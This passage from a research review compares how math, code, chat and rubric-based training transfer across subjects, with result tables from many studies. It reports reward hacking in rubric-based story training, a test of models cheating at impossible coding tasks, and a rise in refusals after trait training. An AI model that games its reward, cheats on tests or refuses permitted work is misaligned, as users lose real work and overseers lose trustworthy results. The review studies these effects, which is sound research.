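*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* challenges the controlled study more directly. Its researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through about 20,000 examples, they saw the familiar pattern of strong gains in mathematics and weak or negative results elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, code scores rose from the base model's 37.5 to 55.1, science from 44.1 to 63.3, and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9. Huan and colleagues had stopped their SFT after one and a half passes, so they may have tested the model when its results outside mathematics were at their weakest.

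Longer training did not prevent every decline. Another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, still lost about four points on IFEval after eight passes through the training data. Qwen's code score fell to 20.4 when it was trained on poorer solutions.

The size of each training step also matters. Huan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls that size, 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the methods calculate their adjustments differently, but a high rate can do damage by itself. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that with gentler SFT settings a model scored only one point lower on a new tool-use task and kept nine more points on its older abilities. When they changed the settings for the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had trained on MMLU, SFT matched RL's gain and caused essentially no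 forgetting.

On-policy training did keep an advantage in one of their experiments, which used multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. Ordinary SFT gained 23.3 points on those questions and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while an on-policy variant gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, though it too caused serious forgetting at high ones. On-policy training therefore looks more like a safer default than the only way to avoid forgetting. This also fits *RL's Razor*, since training in small steps is another way to keep a model close to the original.

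Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting appeared on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, so the models may have kept more knowledge than their written answers suggested.

### Mixing in general data, and too much reinforcement learning

Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing ordinary conversations into the mathematics training data. Zhou and colleagues did this because models that finished their training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples could stop understanding other kinds of instructions. With equal amounts of mathematics and conversation, their short-solution models still got worse on most reasoning tests, but always by less than five points.

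The extra data is expensive. *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that mixing often preserves general ability, but that the best proportion varies by subject and developers have to find it by trial and error. The kind of data probably matters too. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), SFT on several specialized tasks at once still lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 14.3 points. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines mixing with the on-policy idea by having the model answer questions from its earlier training again and adding the good answers to the new training data.

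Prolonged RL can also cause forgetting. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that because RL tends to keep a model close to the original, the model mostly gets better at problems it could already solve. Training on hard problems moves it further from the original and does more to extend the range of problems it can solve, but training on them for too long can make it forget easier ones.

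The clearest example is an image classifier that had seen some digits far more often than others. When RL concentrated on the rare digits, the classifier at first recognized a wider range of images. As training continued, it got steadily worse at the common digits, and eventually the range of images it recognized began to shrink. The experiment only involved images of digits, so it doesn't show whether long training on hard mathematics would make a model worse at conversation.

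Results for one RL model in Huan and colleagues' survey suggest that large losses can happen outside mathematics. DAPO-Qwen-32B's score rose from 10.7 to 57.0 on AIME 2024 and from 42.1 to 86.1 on planning, but fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, the test of telling fact from invention. Other details of its training or the grading may explain the drops, but RL didn't guarantee that the model would keep its old abilities.

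### Keeping an ability and improving it

Most of this research is about how to avoid losing existing abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured how much older abilities declined, so their best possible result was usually no change. That result would not show that training in mathematics improves a model's judgment in medicine or law.

If the on-policy explanation is right, large improvements in distant subjects may even be less likely. In the controlled study, RL barely changed the model's output probabilities on IFEval, and the score rose by only 0.8 points. Staying close to the original model explains why RL preserved existing abilities, but not why it would improve answers. The gains in science and code need another explanation, such as the model learning to check its work. SFT on long solutions can also teach this, and in science it came within two points of RL.

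*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* included one test of open-ended answers, which a reward model scored for quality. SFT on long mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 0.53 to 1.42. A copy trained only on the tidy final explanations, with the working removed, scored 2.11 but improved far less in mathematics. The reward model may simply have given higher scores to well-organized answers, which a base model can learn to write without getting better at reasoning.

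## Training experiments that test mathematics and code models on other subjects' exam questions

If mathematics training improves a model in other subjects, the improvement should be easiest to find on multiple-choice exams. Hu and colleagues ran one of the widest searches for such improvements. They called mathematics and code "structured", because each step follows from the last by fixed rules. They called law, finance and medicine "unstructured", because these also need background knowledge, interpretation and a way to handle incomplete or conflicting evidence. Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics and code carried over between the two, but not to the unstructured subjects.

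To check this division, they had one language model solve 1,470 sample tasks and another label each step of its working by type, such as planning or checking. They compared the mix of steps across subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which sums the KL divergences in both directions. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the unstructured subjects, and 0.69 between code and the unstructured subjects. Mathematics and code were the most alike, consistent with the division, although mathematics was much closer to the unstructured subjects than code was.

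### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues used 16 tests to compare 18 released models with the versions they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other subjects. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the unstructured tests.

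The averages combine very different results, with changes on other subjects ranging from −27.9 to +24.3 points. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at what they had practised. Some of the extremes look like grading failures. One model fell from 64.2 to 7.1 on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement, although guessing should score about 50. Another rose from 11.4 to 80.1 on grade-school mathematics. Before this training, it had solved only 0.5% of a set of easy coding problems, so it was probably failing to answer in a usable form.

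### Three copies of one small model

For a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems of one kind. One kind, "knowledge" problems, came from a collection covering many subjects, with mathematics, code and simple fact recall removed.

| Test | Before | Mathematics training | Code training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
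| Mathematics (MATH500) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Code (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

Law scores hardly changed under any of the three kinds of training, while finance scores fell under all three. Medical scores rose in some cases and fell in others, and the MedQA scores are about what guessing would produce on a four-option exam, so they are weak evidence about reasoning.

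To judge whether such changes could be luck, the researchers used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which works with odds instead of percentages. On MATH500, the odds of a right answer were 84.2 to 15.8, or 5.3, before mathematics training and 6.8 after it, a ratio of 1.27. The test compares each benchmark's results before and after training, combines the comparisons across a group of benchmarks, and estimates how often a combined ratio that far from 1 would arise if training had no effect. For the mathematics copy, the combined ratio was 1.19 on mathematics and 0.93 on everything else, both statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

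The test accounts for chance in which questions an exam contains, but not for differences between training runs. In a separate run, the researchers tested a mathematics copy after one pass through the problems, which is nominally the same training. It scored 30.8 on MedQA instead of 23.3, and 72.6 on MATH500 instead of 87.1. Whether those gaps come from the training or the grading, they are larger than most of the effects in the table.

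The medical result also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the same mathematics training, its MedQA score rose from 20.1 to 53.5, and its combined result outside mathematics improved significantly. Mathematics problems contain almost no medicine, so the model must already have learned many of the answers but failed to give them properly. Its LegalBench score again barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.5.

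The flat legal scores are therefore the study's most consistent evidence against transfer. But the 1.5B model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so this experiment measures the effect of more reasoning training, not of the first round. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Hu and colleagues cautiously conclude that gains "generalize inconsistently".

### Does training on messier subjects help more?

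Hu and colleagues also reported transfer in the opposite direction. Among the released models, those trained on unstructured material gained 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in code. The researchers suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, so practising it also exercises structured reasoning.

The pattern looks much less general in the individual scores. Neither finance model fits it, since one improved on none of the four mathematics tests and the other got worse on three. Most of the average gain seems to come from a single NVIDIA model whose listed RL training was in following instructions. Its AIME score rose from 2.9 to 56.2, which is hard to attribute to that training alone. In the controlled experiment, knowledge training produced a statistically significant gain in mathematics, but of only 0.5 to 4.4 points on each test. The copy of the model that received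 this training got worse on the unstructured tests as a group.

Two reports suggest the same at a larger scale. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took a model already strong in mathematics, code and science, trained it with RL on subjects such as humanities and sociology, and saw significant improvements in every field. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that office tasks and programming both require a model to break up a large goal, gather scattered evidence and keep early mistakes from spoiling later steps. The experiment didn't isolate these shared demands as the cause of the improvement, and the Nemotron gains could come from further RL of almost any kind.

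Training on mathematics seems to improve code more than training on code improves mathematics. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), RL on mathematics alone raised the model's code score from 64.6 to 68.6. RL on code alone raised the code score to 70.8 but lowered the mathematics score slightly, from 79.6 to 79.2. The science score changed by less than a point in both cases.

### Six subjects, and what the model had already read

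Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, asked which subjects benefit from training on other subjects. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields, including simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and tables (answering questions about data in tables). They trained separate copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from each field, and another on all 18,000. The figures are gains in percentage points.

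| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
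| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on science improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Logic scores rose 25 points after training on logic problems, but no more than 4.4 after training on any other field. When models were trained on a single field, the best results on simulation and tables also came from training on those fields. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed a similar pattern. Each test used at most 200 questions, so small differences mean little. This probably explains the odd result that training on science raised science scores less than training on any other field did.

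Cheng and colleagues propose that base models read a lot of mathematics, code and science before RL begins, so almost any practice brings out what they learned in those subjects, while a rarer skill has to be taught. This explanation applies the elicitation idea subject by subject and fits the results, but the researchers inferred how familiar each subject was and didn't measure how much of it was in the training text.

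The same study found that harder practice problems can narrow the benefit. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems raised the model's AIME score 5.9 points more than training on a mixture of difficulties did, but left its score 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller base model. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised its MATH500 score by 18 to 24 points, close to the 26 points gained from training on mathematics. On a logic test, the model scored about 21% before training, 97.7% after logic training and only 30.3% after mathematics training.

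Training on mathematics raised the science score by 9 points, compared with 27 for training on science. The model trained on mathematics still scored only 19.6% on GPQA, a four-option exam where guessing would score 25%, so its gain may come from answering more questions in a readable form. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points of its science score, while one trained in the reverse order ended slightly better at science than a model trained on science alone.

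### How little it takes to raise a base model's score

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly on a single mathematics problem. Its average score across mathematics, science, engineering and other subjects rose from 6.4 to as much as 29.2, depending on the problem. Training on the MATH collection of 8,000 problems raised it only to 19.5. One mathematics problem can't teach a model biology, so the gain must come from something the model could already do.

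With one example problem in its prompt, the untrained model averaged up to 19.4, the same as after training on the whole collection. Large gains in distant subjects are weak evidence of better reasoning if showing the model an example can produce much of the same effect.

Formatting can also make a model appear to get worse. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. After the base model was trained on competition-style mathematics, its score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on one basic programming test and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on another. It seems unlikely that the model became both better and much worse at writing short programs, so the fall may reflect formatting.

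The researchers also varied the standard text that surrounds each question. One copy of the conversational model, trained on puzzles, solved 73.2% of the MATH500 problems when this text matched the text used in its training, but only 1.8% with the developer's usual text. A study that uses the same prompt for every model could easily misreport this gap as catastrophic forgetting.

Some effects also reversed when training started from the conversational version. Code training made the base model worse at mathematics tests and at one kind of puzzle, but slightly improved the conversational model on most of the same tests. Mathematics training raised the base model from almost zero to 21.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The conversational version had already scored 31.5% before this training.

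### Larger models disagree

Later experiments with larger models have also produced mixed results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. This may be partly because the Qwen model was a base model, while the Gemma model had already learned to hold conversations. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training barely changed performance in code and science at any model size, and that 14B models got worse at Zebra puzzles.

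The Berkeley team offers a way to explain such mixed results. In their theory, a model first picks a strategy for a question and then carries it out. Training keeps the strategies that earned rewards on similar problems, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. If $P_0$ gives the probabilities before training, the chance of picking a strategy that works on a new question becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works}) = \frac{P_0(\text{rewarded and works})}{P_0(\text{rewarded})}$$

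Suppose a model answers a certain kind of legal question by recalling a similar case 50% of the time, calculating 30% of the time, and ruling out options 20% of the time. Mathematics training rewards only the last two, and afterward the model calculates 60% of the time and rules out options 40% of the time. Its chance of choosing an approach that works doubles from 20% to 40% if the question can only be answered by ruling out options, but falls from 50% to zero if it can only be answered by recalling a case.

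The theory describes an extreme case that real training does not match exactly. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Still, the theory explains how the same training can help with one set of legal questions and hurt with another, even when both have an answer key.

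### Missing facts and poor reasoning

A model can also get an exam question wrong because it lacks a fact, which it can't work out by checking its arithmetic. For example, to choose an antibiotic for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the model has to know which antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect.

In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much general training improves a model's answers to medical questions. They started from a 7B Qwen model that could already hold conversations and read images, so better formatting is a less likely explanation for its gains.

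| Training | Score on health questions |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, code and science | 50.4 |
| RL on mathematics | 50.7 |
| SFT on mathematics, code and science, then RL on mathematics | 53.1 |
| RL on medical questions | 53.6 |

RL on mathematics raised scores on the health questions half as much as RL on medicine did. Adding SFT to the mathematics RL nearly closed the gap, but the combination used far more training, and its science questions may have supplied some useful facts. The mathematics-trained model wrote longer answers, averaging 166 words instead of 105. More thorough working may have helped it, but the medically trained model scored higher with answers averaging only 87 words. The combined model improved again when Liu and colleagues trained it further on medical text.

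*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tried to measure models' knowledge separately from their reasoning. The researchers split each model's written reasoning into steps, checked the facts in each step against medical textbooks, and measured how much the step raised the probability of the right answer. They then gave the same medical training to two 7B models, an ordinary Qwen base model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the ordinary model averaged 60.0% on five medical tests and the distilled model averaged 31.5%.

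The two models' steps were about equally useful for reaching the answer, but the facts were right in 64% of the ordinary model's steps and 54% of the distilled model's. On four of the five tests, accuracy was also more closely related to the factual correctness of the steps than to their usefulness. A language model split the reasoning into steps and checked the facts, so the percentages are approximate. The gap in final scores is much too large for errors in that process to explain, and it suggests that extensive training on mathematics and code can make a model harder to train in medicine.

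*DeReason* (2026) trains models on science and engineering problems, using SFT for those that depend on recalling facts and RL for those that depend on reasoning. This worked better than splitting the same problems between the two methods at random. RL rewards answers the model already produces occasionally, so it is a poor way to teach a fact the model has never learned.

Reasoning models' exam results show a similar division. *MediQAl* (2025) is a set of French medical exam questions, each labelled as testing either understanding or multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models outscored their ordinary counterparts by more on the reasoning questions. On multiple-choice questions, ordinary models scored about 5.5 points lower on reasoning than on understanding, while reasoning models scored about two points lower.

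### Picking an option and giving advice

On MediQAl's open-ended questions, that advantage almost disappeared. Both kinds of model scored more than seven points lower on questions that required reasoning. Some of the distilled DeepSeek models made up multiple-choice options while working on open-ended questions.

A legal exam question might quote a clause from a lease and offer four readings, one of them correct. In practice, a tenant who is afraid of her landlord might bring a lawyer a pile of letters. Without a list of options, the lawyer has to find the clause, notice that one letter may have waived it, and decide whether enforcing it is worth losing the apartment. A model's LegalBench score could stay flat while the model got better at this work, or rise while it got worse, so studies of conversation and expert-graded work have to test this ability directly.

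A model's exam score can also improve while its explanations get worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Their answers became more accurate and their confidence better matched how often they were right, but the facts in their written reasoning, which a patient would read as the reasons for the advice, became much less reliable. A clinical expert who checked 150 reasoning steps without knowing which model had written them found the same decline.

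## Training experiments on open-ended conversation and writing

A model trained on mathematics usually differs from one trained for conversation in both its training prompts and what it was rewarded for. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the rewards separately, so their experiment is one of the most direct tests of whether open-ended work needs its own training signal.

They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, each time making 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from three sources:

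- Mathematics: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, also with known answers.
- Chat: open requests, such as recommending affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

They paired the first two kinds with either a verifier or a reward model, and chat with a reward model only.

Two tests measured conversation. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. In both, a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval also adjusts the score for answer length.

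| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
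| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and code scores are similar in every trained row. Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500, although only about 4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The conversation scores differ much more, with chat training scoring about twice as high on AlpacaEval as mathematics training with a verifier. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to close that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a released model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

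Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in conversation require a reward model, but their results suggest that the prompts matter at least as much. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Switching from mathematics to chat prompts, with the same reward model, added another 26.9. This makes sense because good responses to a question with one right answer are similar, so there is little difference for the reward model to score. On the web questions, which leave more room for different answers, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points.

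Training on conversations isn't enough either. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 written conversations, its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6.

The experiment covered only single replies, and the models answered without reasoning separately first. Their typical MATH500 answer stayed at around 500 tokens, about as long as the base model's. The results are therefore evidence about RL with a verifier, but not about the very long reasoning that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are known for.

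### Learning to answer at all

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. The base model had never learned to hold a conversation, and on Arena-Hard about a quarter of its answers ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 3% after the training. A judge will probably mark down an answer that never ends, even if its first paragraph is sensible, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from learning to finish answers rather than from transfer of reasoning.

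The timing of the gains also suggests that mathematics practice taught the model to give a complete, relevant answer and not much more, since we would then expect an early jump followed by a plateau. The AlpacaEval score was 3.0 after one pass through the mathematics problems and 27.2 after five, and the next ten passes added less than three points. With chat prompts and a reward model, the score was 42.4 after five passes and kept climbing to 61.2.

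Yin and colleagues ran a better check by starting from a model that could already converse, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while training it on chat with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. But the mathematics training raised its MATH500 score by only three points, so there wasn't much improvement to transfer.

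Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar test in which the model learned more mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 answers to varied requests, each preceded by a written plan. They then trained copies of it with RL for the same number of steps on mathematics, on chat, or on an equal mixture of the two. Their second conversation test, WildBench, uses 1,024 requests from real users. Scores range from −100 to 100, and zero means the model's answers are as good as GPT-4's reference answers.

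| RL after fine-tuning | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Equal mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Here mathematics training raised mathematics scores by about six points but did not improve conversation, and chat training barely improved mathematics. Transfer in both directions nearly disappeared once a model knew how to answer.

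Most of the 25.6-point AlpacaEval gain in the Qwen experiment probably came from the base model learning to give a usable answer. This isn't certain, because the checks used Llama models. The two families learned from different text, and Qwen might benefit more from mathematics training.

### Rewarding an answer for its key points

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used reference answers instead of a reward model to compute rewards for open-ended work. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the references, picked out the key points of each and listed a few keywords for every point. It also wrote short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, the reward was the average of a content score and a style score.

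For each key point, the content score compares two lists, the keywords in the order the reference uses them and the keywords in the order the model uses them. It finds the longest sequence that appears in both lists in the same order and divides its length by the length of the longer list:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{length of longest shared sequence}}{\text{length of longer list}}$$

Suppose the keywords for a question about a rental deposit are "deposit", "30 days" and "letter". An answer that uses all three but swaps the last two scores 2/3. An answer that repeats each one three times still has the three in the right order, but its own keyword list has nine entries, so it scores 3/9. When Jiang and colleagues counted how many keywords appeared, without this penalty, the model wrote extremely long answers to fit more of them in, and its average score on open-ended tests dropped from 31.1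 to 17.8.

They compared this reward with ordinary mathematics training by giving copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base 10,000 prompts each.

| Training | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended prompts, reference-based reward | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Mathematics training improved open-ended work 60% as much as direct training did, and open-ended training improved mathematics 64% as much. Yin and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two directions. Chat training raised MATH500 scores 93% as much as mathematics training did, while mathematics training raised AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as chat training did.

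Both experiments started from base models, so the same doubt applies to the first 13 points of open-ended improvement here. Running RL isn't enough to produce them, since random rewards raised the average only from 9.6 to 11.0. The average is also a little odd. It includes IFEval, which a program grades, and is barely affected by MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10 while the other tests are scored out of 100.

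### Reasoning before a reply

If training on mathematics teaches a model useful ways of reasoning, they might help only when the model can reason before it replies. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to write a plan before replying to ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring only the reply. For each of these models, they trained a matching one that replied directly, which separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of the reward.

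| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average on three chat tests, direct reply | Average on three chat tests, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| After RL with a reward model | 35.8 | 44.0 |

Training with the reward model added 17.3 points without any reasoning. Reasoning added another 8.2 points after training had rewarded it for producing better replies, but only about one point before. Prompting a model to reason without such training can even lower its score. When told to plan before answering, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 16.3 to −14.5 on WildBench.

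After RL, the model more often began its plans by listing the constraints in a request and went back to revise earlier parts, according to a comparison of plans from before and after training made with the help of a judge model. These habits resemble the checking and backtracking that mathematics training strengthens, but the model learned them during training on chat.

Released models that learned long reasoning from mathematics did much worse. The version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored −10.2 on WildBench, compared with 38.1 for Bhaskar and colleagues' model from the same base. OpenThinker2-7B scored 15.8, and further chat training raised its score only to 21.7. These models differ from Bhaskar and colleagues' in much more than training subject, so this comparison is weaker than the controlled one. It still shows that a model can reason at length and be mediocre at conversation.

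The training needs a good reward model. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 14.8 on the chat tests when trained with ArmoRM, an older and weaker reward model, and 39.0 with a newer one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1 over the whole procedure. The researchers suspect that even a good model of human preferences can't reliably detect whether an answer has obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

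### Using both signals

If conversation needs its own training signal, developers will want to know how much adding that signal lowers performance in mathematics. Yin and colleagues combined training on conversation and mathematics in several ways.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
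| Half mathematics with a verifier, half chat with a reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier, then chat with a reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with a reward model, then mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

All four combinations kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in conversation. A verifier seems to help a little on the hardest problems, but two runs of the first mixture with different random seeds differed by up to about two points on most tests, so small gaps are weak evidence. The two-stage runs also had twice as much training.

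Mathematics training after chat training lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, a drop too large to dismiss so easily. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, so the evidence that the model lost its ability to converse is weak, but the order of training may matter.

The half-and-half mixtures in the other two experiments gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues' mixture matched the specialists in both areas. Bhaskar and colleagues' mixture came close to the specialists in mathematics and on WildBench but scored 13 points lower on AlpacaEval. At this small scale, adding a signal for open-ended work seems to cause a fairly small loss in performance elsewhere.

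### Training against a rubric

Fiction is a harder case because readers disagree about what makes a story good. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) based *Rubric Curriculum RL* on the idea that a model may recognize the better of two stories even when it can't reliably write it. They had Qwen3-4B write several stories for each prompt and a frozen copy of the model compare them in pairs on a single criterion, such as plot. Every 100 training steps, they added another criterion and gave it half the total weight.

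Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had picked the trained model's story 70.5% of the time independently of the others, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were probably responding to real differences between the stories.

The criteria were introduced gradually in response to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version showed no consistent improvement. When the model was trained on one criterion at a time, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. A verifier for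 mathematics doesn't become less useful in this way as training continues, because a correct answer stays correct. Open-ended work may need its own training signal, and developers may have to keep changing it.

Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to health questions. Their model improved on its starting version by 14.6% on HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by physicians, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. But they drew the 13 training criteria from the benchmark's grading rubrics, so the model may partly have learned what scores well on this particular test.

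Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, used a different rubric for each writing request, both to guide the model before it wrote and to calculate its reward. Their 4B model's score on WritingBench rose from 0.681 to 0.863. It beat every larger model in the comparison except the researchers' own 8B version. The 32B model that had written its training examples and graded its work scored 0.788. The researchers also checked the gains with four judge models and four human experts. However, WritingBench grades each answer against criteria generated for that request, much as the training did. It seems more likely that the small model became very good at satisfying such criteria than that it writes better than models many times its size.

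Neither project compared training on its rubrics with training on mathematics. Their results show that a training signal for writing can improve writing, but not that such a signal is necessary.

### One signal for many subjects

Even if judgment needs its own training signal, it may not need a separate one for every field. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far the effects of such a signal spread. They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. For comparison, they trained a second model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

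The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The evaluations included tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

Two further models tested transfer between subjects:

- One practised the traits only in health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 compared with 0.136.
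- The other practised the traits in every subject except health and science, and still improved on evaluations of health and mental health, including some graded against physicians' criteria.

As another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven of them, so the choice of reward can decide the result when prompts are open-ended. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prompts seemed to matter more than the choice of reward, but a different reward could change little on mathematics problems.

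The model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The rise in refusals doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. A more serious limitation is that many of the evaluations test conduct, such as whether a model lies or cheats, and a model could become more honest without getting better at deciding whether a client should settle. The researchers also acknowledge that tests which look unrelated may depend on the same tendency toward honesty, in which case the improvement transferred less far than it appears to have.

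The results weaken the case for a separate training signal in each subject, since a signal for honest, careful advice in health carried over to quite different settings. But they don't show that mathematics could have supplied that signal. OpenAI's comparison model went through a realistic round of standard RL, and replacing a twentieth of that training with rewards for good conduct still made a large difference.

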